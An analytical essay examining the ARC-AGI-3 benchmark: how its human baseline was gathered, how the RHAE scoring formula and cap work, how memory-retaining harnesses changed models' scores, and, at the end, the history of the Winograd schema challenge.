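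People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so a person's score on one test is partial evidence of their other abilities. Machines' abilities are less closely linked. StochasticGoose, which has no language ability, came first in the preview competition with 12.58%, while the best entry that used a language model scored 8.04%. Neither score is high, and the preview games were too easy to solve by random search, but the result still shows that a system can lead on these games without any command of language.

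A grid game that leaves out language gives better control over prior knowledge, but it covers less of ordinary life than GAIA and SimpleBench do. With those two, it is harder to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen something similar in training.

Ying and colleagues hope to escape the trade-off. They argue that people invent games as practice for life, so a machine that excelled at every conceivable human game would have the abilities needed to flourish in the human world. The argument has some merit, since human games include charades, poker, football and elaborate role-playing, but it supports a test covering that whole range, which nobody has built. Their filters removed games that take a long time to play or need special knowledge, and the copies use only a keyboard. They acknowledge that the first hundred games are mostly casual and cover a restricted part of the range.

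Other tests cover some of the gaps. The *Gaia2 Leaderboard* describes a successor to GAIA in which assistants have to deal with unclear requests, time limits, changing conditions and other agents. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and found little evidence that they learned from earlier games. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later and may do better. ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal this weakness because it measures how a system copes with each game on first contact, not what it remembers the next day.

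The environments are a good test of one important ability, working out how an unfamiliar system behaves by acting on it. Engineers use this ability to diagnose faulty machines, and other people use it to learn how a new phone works. It is probably useful in more kinds of work than skill at chess is. But a repair job may also involve calming an angry customer and handling tools in poor light, and an employer can't judge from a grid-game score whether a machine could do either.

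## The human baseline and the scoring formula

When a machine plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, the raw result is a list of moves. To compare that result with human performance, somebody has to watch people play the same game, decide which of them to compare the machine with, and choose a scoring formula. Each step affects the score, and different but equally defensible choices could place the same play well above or well below human level.

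### The players in San Francisco

Many people played the preview games online in 2025, but ARC Prize did not use their results as the human baseline. It explained that some of them might have played anonymously before logging in, so a recorded first run might not have been their first. Instead, the foundation recruited people to play in person at a testing centre in San Francisco.

In each 90-minute session, participants worked through a series of candidate environments and had one attempt at each. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. The foundation prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on an environment and cut them off after 30. It paid them $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each environment they finished. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nobody told them that the test had anything to do with AI, and they received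 the same prompt and list of available actions as the models.

The foundation's blog post on the study gives the number of participants as 458, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486. Neither explains the difference, which may come from sessions that the foundation added or excluded between the two counts. The difference is too small to affect any of the conclusions below.

The participants came from the general public, and the foundation did not select them for any skill. However, they were not a random sample of adults, because they all had to be able and willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in one American city. Burnell and colleagues ask for a representative sample and equal conditions. The study comes fairly close to equal conditions but not to a representative sample.

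The human baseline also excludes very short plays and low-effort sessions. The foundation thought that people who rushed past the harder environments had misunderstood how the payments worked. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try. But it raises the human success rate, while a model's run still counts if it stops after 20 moves.

### Panel solvability and individual success

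ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments is about a panel of people as a group, not the average person. Suppose ten people attempt ten riddles, and only two people solve each one. The group has solved every riddle, so its panel solvability is 100%, but the average person has solved only 20%.

The foundation has published how many people played each of the 25 public environments and how many finished every level. The table shows a selection of these figures.

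| Environment | Plays | Full solves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R11L | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| CD82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| LS20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| LP85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| SP80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| BP35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Players fully solved the environment in 42% of plays. LP85 lowers this figure slightly because so many people played it, and the average is 45% if each environment counts equally. In 15 of the 25 environments, most players did not finish.

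Some of those players nearly finished. In BP35, which has nine levels, two people finished and four more completed eight. In LF52, four of the 11 players stopped one level short of the end. Others got stuck much earlier. In KA59, three of the ten players never got past the first level, which is supposed to be an easy tutorial.

ARC Prize deliberately made the public environments easier than the private ones, for both people and AI. Its official scores come from the private environments, where the typical participant's success rate is therefore probably below 42%.

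Earlier tests in the series show a similar gap between the panel and the individual. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that the 98% human score on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. It also cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. They averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder public evaluation tasks. Ten workers were assigned to each evaluation task, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

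The human score on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard became 100%, which is a panel's score, not an individual's. ARC Prize also gives a 60% average for individuals but doesn't make clear which tasks it covers. The post's author estimates that individuals averaged 53% or less on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, because nine or ten people tried each task and, on average, about 4.8 of them solved it.

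| Test | Solved by at least one or two people | Average individual result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 99% | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | 60%, or about 53% on the ranking tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3, public environments | 100% | 42% of plays |

The figures in the last column don't all use the same measure, so they don't show that people find each new test harder. An ARC-AGI-3 solve requires completing six to ten levels in a row, and someone with a 90% chance of passing each of eight levels would finish all eight only 43% of the time.

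### Whether people failed or gave up

A possible defence of the human players is that the payment scheme encouraged them to quit. The ARC-AGI-2 post makes this argument about that test, where participants also had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solve. Suppose a player is stuck and thinks another ten minutes would give a 20% chance of solving the task, while a new task would offer a 40% chance in the same time. Staying is worth $1 on average and moving on is worth $2, so players who want to earn the most should abandon hard tasks early.

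The crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1 had less reason to quit. They received $10 for attempting five tasks, plus $1 if they had solved the one that the researchers picked at random. They did better than the ARC-AGI-2 participants, but their tasks were also easier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay. The post also raises the possibility that some ARC-AGI-2 tasks have several legitimate answers, in which case even a perfect solver would sometimes need luck to find the intended one. This matters less in ARC-AGI-3, where the player keeps going until the game accepts a solution.

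The timings from San Francisco are consistent with many people giving up. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, well before the 20-minute mark at which the foundation prompted players to stop, while the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. A panel with a fixed list of environments and no reason to hurry would probably have solved more than 42%. Nobody knows how many more, because the people who quit early may have had the least idea of what to do.

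Early quitting could also make the machine's target harder to reach. The foundation calculates its baseline for each level only from the people who completed it. Someone who would have finished in 200 moves but left after 100 is not ranked, so the ranked players seem to need fewer moves than the whole group would have needed.

### From moves to a score

The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a machine takes with the human baseline. An action is any move or command the machine submits to the game, so its reasoning and tool use do not count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the four steps of the calculation.

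1. For each level, rank the first-time players who completed it by how few actions they used, and take the upper median as the baseline *h*. This is the middle player or, if the number is even, the slower of the middle two. With four or five finishers it is the third.
2. If the machine completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is *S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²). If it does not complete the level, *S* is 0.
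3. Weight each level by its number, so that level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. For a game with *n* levels of which the machine completes the first *k*, the game score is the smaller of two quantities: (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) and (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*).
4. Average the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels and the machine completes four of them.

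| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The machine scored 5.5/15, or 36.7%, although it completed 80% of the levels. With perfect efficiency on the first four, it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%, the most anyone can get without completing the fifth.

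The foundation's paper also uses five levels in its formula, but the public environments have six to ten. The last level accounts for 29% of the weight in a six-level environment and 18% in a ten-level one.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In VC33, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly reflect the later level. The foundation took the general idea for RHAE from a common robotics measure, which gives a robot that reaches its destination a score equal to the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path it took. RHAE replaces the shortest path with a human result and squares the ratio.

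### Scores that stay near zero and then jump

Squaring makes a large difference when a machine is much less efficient than the baseline.

| Actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 2 times as many | 25% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 1.2 times as many | 69% |
| The same number | 100% |

Each halving of the number of actions multiplies the score by four, until the machine gets past the baseline. A machine that cuts its actions from ten times the human number to five times gains three points. If it later goes from twice the human number to matching it, it gains 75. Developers could make steady progress for a long time while the score barely rises, and then see it increase sharply within a few months.

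The scoring curve starts even flatter on the official leaderboard. To limit costs, the foundation stops a run when the machine has used five times the baseline on a level, so a machine that would have finished at ten times the baseline gets 0 instead of 1%. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true in percentage points. But the cut-off also prevents the machine from reaching later levels, where it might have done better.

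Very different performances can therefore produce the same very low score. A machine that completed only the first level of every six-level game, with three times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.5%. So would one that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in nine and completed nothing else. This also happens with middling scores. A result of 25% could come from a slow but general learner that completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions, or from a machine that is not very general, which matches the baseline on every level of a quarter of the games and never completes a level in the others. Anyone who reports an RHAE score should also give the number of levels completed.

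The formula thus explains part of the rise from under 1% in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September, because it magnified the last stage of the improvement and hid any earlier gains.

### The cap, and an error in the equation

The foundation limits the credit for beating the baseline, but its documents give different limits. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of about 132%, while the text around it gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize confirms in its scoring documentation that a machine can receive "at most 1.15" for a level. *VISTA* (2026), whose experiments used the official scorer, gives a formula that squares the ratio before applying the cap, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the scorer in the same way. The printed equation is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

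A machine reaches the true cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. Its surplus on one level can make up for extra actions on another. If it earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take nearly 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. Under the printed equation, it could have taken 68% more.

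The easiest levels matter even less. If the machine earns the maximum on levels 2 to 5, it scores 100% no matter how slowly it completes level 1. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates what a perfect score means when it says that the AI has matched or beaten the median human's efficiency on every level of every environment.

Fast play cannot make up for a level that the machine never completes, because the first quantity in step 3 limits the game score. *Witness* (2026) points this out in adapting the formula to a different set of puzzles. With maximum scores on four levels out of five, the weighted average would be 76.7%, but the game score would be 66.7%.

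### The revision of April 2026

The scoring rules were harsher at launch. In March 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, because the foundation excluded the best one to avoid freak results, and that a level could earn at most 100%. On 14 April, the baseline became the median and the cap rose to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

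The foundation gave two reasons. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was shorter, and those who guessed wrong could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions. If the second-best player had guessed right, the baseline rewarded luck. The foundation had also seen players comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the old cap gave them no extra credit to offset the weak level.

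If five people completed a level in 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 actions, the baseline would have been 10 under the launch rules and would be 12 now.

| Player's actions | Score under the launch rules | Score since April |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 115% |
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 12 | 69% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 56% |
| 24 | 17% | 25% |
| Average | 65% | 82% |

ARC Prize puts the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That seems low for people, given how much the players in the example gain, and ARC Prize doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. The effect is limited partly because the second-best player is also the upper median when only two or three people finish a level. This happened on the last level of five public environments, where the baseline still comes from the second-best player in a panel of 10 to 14.

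The same update replaced fifteen of the public games with new versions, and *Workspace Optimization* found that their baselines had changed too, so scores on the public games from before and after 14 April are not strictly comparable.

### What a typical person would score

The five people in the table above average only 82%, although a score of 100% is often described as human level. Their average is below 100% because squaring lowers slow players' scores a lot, while the cap limits how much fast players can gain. All five completed the level. If five others had tried and failed, the average for all ten would be 41%.

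The example is invented, but there is some indirect evidence that the real figure is similar. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, compared AI systems with 340 of the published human plays. For each of the 25 public games, they ranked each system among the people who had played it by levels completed, breaking ties by number of actions. They then averaged each system's rank across the games, counting any remaining tie as half a win.

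| AI system | RHAE on the public games | Share of human plays it beat |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | 38.1% | 40% |
| TELL | 43.9% | 53% |
| NOOA with GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 58% |
| NOOA with GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | 82% |

A system scoring in the low forties did about as well as the middle of the human range. This is only a rough guide to what people would score, because Lehmann and colleagues ranked plays by progress and actions and did not calculate a human RHAE. The shares also describe plays rather than people, since the published data do not show which plays came from the same person.

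Even so, the figures suggest that a typical participant would score far below 100% on RHAE. A machine that scored 60% could be below the human baseline and still better than most of the people who took the test. The foundation could make this clear by scoring every human play with the same formula, including plays that score zero, and publishing the average beside the machines' results. In its paper, it has already scored every human play this way for one environment, RE86.

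### Objections to the formula

Critics of RHAE complain most about the choice of baseline. A person who fails a level drops out of the calculation, while a machine that fails gets a zero. The difference has the most effect on late levels, which carry the most weight and which only the more able or persistent players reach. In BP35, the baseline for the ninth level depends on two people out of 14.

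ARC Prize wants the baseline to represent "strong but representative human efficiency". It has a practical reason to count only players who completed a level, since no one can know how many actions the others would have needed. Competent play is also a sensible target for a machine meant to learn as well as people do. But the baseline is better described as competent than typical. It is also a composite, because the foundation picks the median separately for each level. A player with an even chance of matching it on any given level would match it on all six levels of a game only once in 64 games.

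Critics say the squared penalty makes machines look worse than they are. The foundation answers that without squaring, a machine that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks, which would make it hard to tell nearly human play from much poorer play. It also wants to discourage brute force, where a machine tries everything until something works. These are fair reasons, and squaring does not affect whether a machine reaches the baseline on a level.

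Squaring affects how levels combine, and it can put a less consistent machine ahead even though the formula is meant to reward general ability. A machine that completes every level with 1.4 times the human number of actions would score 71% without squaring and 51% with it. A machine that matches people on half of the games but needs four times as many actions on the rest would score 63% without squaring and 53% with it.

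The cap has the opposite effect, since it stops a machine from making up for weak games with brilliant ones. ARC Prize introduced it to deal with accidents, such as a machine finding an exploit that completes a level in two actions when people need 20. Without the cap, that level's ratio would dominate the game's score. Critics are right that the cap leaves little room to measure superhuman play. Lehmann and colleagues ran their own software with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and both scored 100% on the public games. Opus 5 needed 6,641 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol 7,766, but the score could not reflect the difference, because Opus 5 had reached the cap on 171 of the 183 levels and GPT-5.6 Sol on 167. For a test of parity this is a small loss. The formula is meant to show whether a machine keeps up with people everywhere, and other measures can show how far ahead it is, such as the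 uncapped score that *Witness* also reports.

The decision to count only actions is probably a bigger problem for the claim that the test favours people. ARC Prize chose actions because they provide a common unit for people and machines, whose time and energy are hard to compare. But a machine can think between moves for as long as its budget allows. On the last level of KA59, the system built by Lehmann and colleagues made only three moves while it spent a long time correcting its model of the game and checking a complete route. It then made the remaining 88 moves quickly. A person in San Francisco had about 20 minutes for the whole game and no computer to simulate it on.

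People also had little reason to save moves, because the foundation paid them for finishing, however many keys they pressed to see what happened. A few still restarted levels they had already worked out so that they could solve them more neatly. The prompt for the models doesn't mention efficiency either, but developers know how the scoring works and can build systems that test an idea in simulation before using an action on it. If the foundation paid its next group of players a bonus for every action they saved, the human baseline would probably be harder to beat.

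## Tools, memory and instructions during the test

A model that fails an ARC-AGI-3 game may be unable to work out the rules, or it may have worked them out ten moves earlier and then lost them because the test software deleted its reasoning after every move. Cognitive scientists separate the two cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" has made a performance error, whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

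Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that whenever a machine fails at something people can do, researchers should consider both that it lacks the ability and that something kept it from showing it. He borrows the method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they do so because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they knew about gravity.

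Removing an unfair obstacle from a test can also show that a difference in ability remains. Chimpanzees brought up among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees and humans do differ in their ability to learn language.

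Firestone proposes that testers put machines under human constraints, put people under machine constraints, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on the format. That excuse is convincing only if someone changes the suspect condition and the model then succeeds. Testers can try this fairly easily with ARC-AGI-3, because most of the conditions depend on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and input.

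### What people and models see

The participants in San Francisco saw the game as a coloured picture. A model receives each frame as text, in a list of 4,096 cells, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Cells that touch vertically in the picture are a whole row apart in the text. To click, a person points at the target, while a model has to give its position as two numbers from 0 to 63, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* specifies.

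Some critics therefore describe eyesight as a harness that only people get. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format can't be what holds models back, because one model went from 0% to 97.1% on a game when it had the right software around it. That result shows the text contains enough information to play the game well. But the software let the model examine earlier frames with code, so the result doesn't show that reading the numbers is as easy as looking at a picture.

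The Duck, which won ARC Prize's first mid-competition prize in summer 2026, can choose between a picture, the text and a zoomed view of one region. Its makers, Tufa Labs, credit their gains to using pictures and to better underlying models. An easy experiment along Firestone's lines would have people play from the lists of numbers. Most would probably do much worse, and the size of the drop would indicate how much of the human lead comes from seeing the grid.

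### The instructions

The official prompt starts, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains that the last action in the model's reply will take effect and that the reply will be available on the next turn. ARC Prize says that people got the same prompt and that "Humans and AI received identical information." But the participants presumably received an adapted version, since a person pressing keys has no use for advice about the last action in a reply.

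Critics suspect that people knew more about the test than the models did. OpenAI points out that models don't know how the test will score them and can't see their score as they play. An anonymous commenter who thought they had been one of the San Francisco testers, but wasn't certain, recalled instructions about keeping the number of actions low, although being paid for each finished game encouraged them to hurry instead. This is weak evidence, but if the memory is accurate, people knew something about the scoring that the models didn't. ARC Prize could settle the matter by publishing the exact text that participants saw.

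An extra hint of this kind would make the human baseline harder to beat. It would therefore partly explain a model's failure to match people, but it would not weaken a claim that a model had matched them.

### Memory between turns

Memory seems to matter far more. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had catalogued how earlier models went wrong. OpenAI agreed that its model looked confused, but traced much of the confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes accompanying them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to guess what it had been planning.

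The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 frames, whereas the people who finished games while thinking aloud took about 950 actions on average.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and it used compaction instead of deleting old messages, so the model summarised a long conversation and continued from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol completed all six levels.

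OpenAI ran this experiment itself and has an interest in higher scores. However, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, use the same two settings, so the company's engineers didn't invent them for the test. The engineers also estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Sol reached about four fifths of that score with its memory and little more than a quarter without it.

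### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and keeps the notes the model chooses to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

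In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both on its 55 semi-private environments, the private games it uses to test companies' models. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
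| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

Effort made a big difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was off. This is likely because a model with only its notes has to reconstruct the game before each move, which extra thinking helps it do, while a model with the adapter can carry on from where it stopped. But a model with its reasoning off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the 96.7% is probably due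 more to the rest of the conversation, which the adapter also keeps.

Small differences between the adapter runs mean very little. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, and each of the 55 environments is worth 1.8 points. The 1.3-point difference between 98.6% and 99.9% therefore doesn't show that Astra plays better with less reasoning.

Constantin rightly objects to the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, since Sol got its score with the Standard harness. But her headline goes too far in the other direction, because Astra still led Sol by 55 points with the Standard harness. Restoring Sol's memory raised its score to only 38.3% on the public games, so Astra's near-perfect score seems to have required both a stronger model and better memory.

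ARC Prize also reports in its summary, without naming the harness, that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure fits only the adapter runs. RHAE, the score based on action counts, gives at least full marks for each level where a machine beats the baseline. Even if Astra had scored zero on the other 4% of levels, and these were all last levels, which carry the most weight, its total would still have been above 90%, far higher than 62.7%. This assumes that the private games have about as many levels as the public ones.

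On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He cites the 96% figure, so his remark applies to Astra with the adapter. Astra fell well short of the baseline with the Standard harness. It may still have beaten the average participant, if OpenAI's estimate of their score, 48%, is roughly right for the private games too.

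### Tools and the Duke harness

By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, such as code execution. In particular, it avoids web search, which could leak the private games. The human participants had no tools either. However, *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use its company's own tools behind its API (the interface through which outside programs send requests to the model), where the testers can't see them.

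Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. A team at Duke University built one that let a model write and run Python code to look up and process its earlier moves. With this harness, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people took. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full set of public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's, but on BP35 it scored 0% both with and without Duke's harness.

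*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that a harness's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to others. An article by Noqta, a technology website, concludes that such gains don't generalise at all. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the Duke team had worked on, so the 97.1% is a success on an unfamiliar game. The harness evidently carried over to one new game but not to another, and two games are too few to show which result is more typical.

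### Schema and other general harnesses

Later harnesses have done better across the public games. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write its theory of a game as a computer program. The program predicts what each action will do, and the harness checks it against every move so far and reports any mismatch. The model can then use the program to search for a route without using up actions in the game. When the model carries out its plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction. In LS20, for instance, the program predicted that an object would stay orange, but it turned blue, which showed that the program lacked a rule about changing colours.

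Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two alternatives on the 25 public games. One was the official basic harness, in which the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. The other was the programming software that each model's company sells, Claude Code or Codex, in which a model can keep notes and run code.

| Model | Programming software | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
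| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With Schema, Fable 5 completed every game and used only 57% of the human total of actions.

To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary prose lowered this to 58.8%, and removing the search lowered it to 59.2%. The score fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped the model after a wrong prediction. In one level of LS20, the model treated refuelling stations as reusable, continued for 42 actions after the first sign that they were not, and ran out of energy.

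The results for ordinary programming software are perhaps more informative than those for Schema. Nobody designed Claude Code or Codex for grid games, yet they brought the models close to or above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester on the same 25 games. Models that seem to perform very poorly in the basic harness can evidently do much better with tools that programmers use every day.

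All these results come from public games, which ARC Prize excludes from its official leaderboard because a harness's designers can study them. To demonstrate the problem, it released software that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. It is unclear how well public scores predict private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the private games are significantly harder, but ARC Prize wrote in its later testing policy that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set than on the public one.

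Zeng and colleagues partly answered the worry that Schema was tailored to ARC by trying it on other tests. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. Schema helped less at maximum effort, where Astra won all 21 with it and 19 with the basic harness. With Schema, Astra also matched the median of the top 50 human players on MazeBench, a test of long exploration. These results are good evidence that Schema is more than a collection of ARC tricks. But ARC and both of these tests reward discovering hidden rules, so the results don't show much about how well Schema would work on other kinds of task.

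Extra tools and features don't always help. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made its model perform worse, and that the model did better when it could improvise. The third-placed entry in the same competition had its best run with all its optional features switched off.

### Time and money

The San Francisco participants could spend at most 30 minutes on each game. ARC Prize's policy sets no comparable time limit for models, but caps spending at $10,000 per run. Every Astra run in the table cost more than that. According to an ARC Prize *Leaderboard* page from July 2026, the page shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

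With the Standard harness, Astra cost little more than half as much to run at maximum reasoning effort as at medium, because it solved games in fewer actions and ARC Prize paid for fewer replies. The adapter also reduced costs. Constantin reports that on 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, which companies charge for, and were about 3.66 times faster.

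People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. At the rates ARC Prize paid its participants, who played about nine games in a session, a person costs about $17 per game, excluding rent for the testing centre.

These prices don't affect whether Astra can match people at the games, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whom to hire, and they limit who can afford to check the result. A strict spending cap would make scores depend on what companies charge, since a model that reaches the cap this year might finish the same games next year only because prices fell. Reporting the cost beside the score, as ARC Prize does, avoids this problem.

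### Whose ability a harness measures

The case for letting a machine keep its memory during the test is strong. Human participants kept their memories between key presses, and OpenAI trains and sells its models with access to their earlier reasoning. Testing the models without it can underestimate their ability, just as watching how babies hold their toys can underestimate what they know about gravity. To put people under the same constraint, a tester would have to bring in a new person for each move of a game and give them only the previous players' notes. Such a team would probably also fall well short of the human baseline.

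*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias called "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring others against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics examine a machine's performance closely but rarely ask whether the human standard is realistic. A person who forgets a rule halfway through a game can look back at the screen and work it out again, and nobody counts the screen as outside help.

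*ARC-AGI-3* makes the opposing case. The foundation wants to measure a model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into preparing it for the test, and it holds that a future AGI won't need such help. Schema shows why this concern is reasonable, because it contains good advice about how to investigate an unfamiliar system, such as checking a theory against all past observations and stopping when a prediction fails. The participants in San Francisco had neither this advice nor a computer to enforce it.

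Noqta reports that François Chollet's solution is to ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and allow general-purpose settings available to every customer. This would permit retained reasoning and compaction but exclude the Duke harness. Other cases are less clear. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that improves itself as it runs, which sounds general, but he changed it in three ways for ARC-AGI-3. One change made it review its methods whenever the player lost a game or reached a new level.

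A common minimal harness remains useful for comparing one company's model with another's. But it also makes the test favour people even more, so a machine that matched them with only its notes would be more impressive, and a failure would be weaker evidence that the machine lacks the ability. The adapter suits a comparison with people better because it is closer to how both normally work, provided that its features were not designed around the test.

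That condition will become harder to check. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside the models, just as prompting models to reason step by step led to OpenAI's o1. A future model running in the Standard harness might then write and test programs as Schema does. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether its developers had taught it a generally useful way to investigate or had prepared it for games like these.

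## How a narrow system can score well

Matching human scores on a test is good evidence of general ability only if narrow systems rarely do so. Test makers have often wrongly believed their tests met this condition, sometimes even after looking hard for shortcuts a narrow system could use.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2012 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema challenge as an improvement on the Turing test, which he thought rewarded deception. To answer each question, the test-taker must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In the original example, by Terry Winograd of Stanford University, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. Almost everyone takes "they" to mean the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead.

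The questions come in pairs like this so that crude guessing doesn't work. A program that picks the councilmen because the sentence mentions them first will pick them both times and get exactly half the answers right. Levesque also rejected questions that a program could answer from word associations. "The women stopped taking pills because they were carcinogenic" is too easy, since pills can be carcinogenic and women can't. The remaining questions seemed to require common sense, such as knowing what councils and protesters usually want.

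People correctly answer 92 to 96% of Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A sponsor offered $25,000 for a program that scored above 90%. The best of four entrants in 2016 scored 58% in the first round, and the sponsor cancelled the 2018 contest because there were so few prospective entrants.

Language models then improved quickly. One simple method replaces the pronoun with each candidate, giving one sentence where the councilmen feared violence and another where the demonstrators did, and picks the sentence the model rates more probable. This scored 63.7% in June 2018. In 2019 researchers built a collection of 44,000 similar problems, and a language model trained on problems of this kind scored 90.1% on the original questions. GPT-3 scored 88.3% a year later with no special training. OpenAI found 132 of the questions in GPT-3's training text, but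 this explained little of the result, since the score was less than three points lower on the questions OpenAI judged clean.

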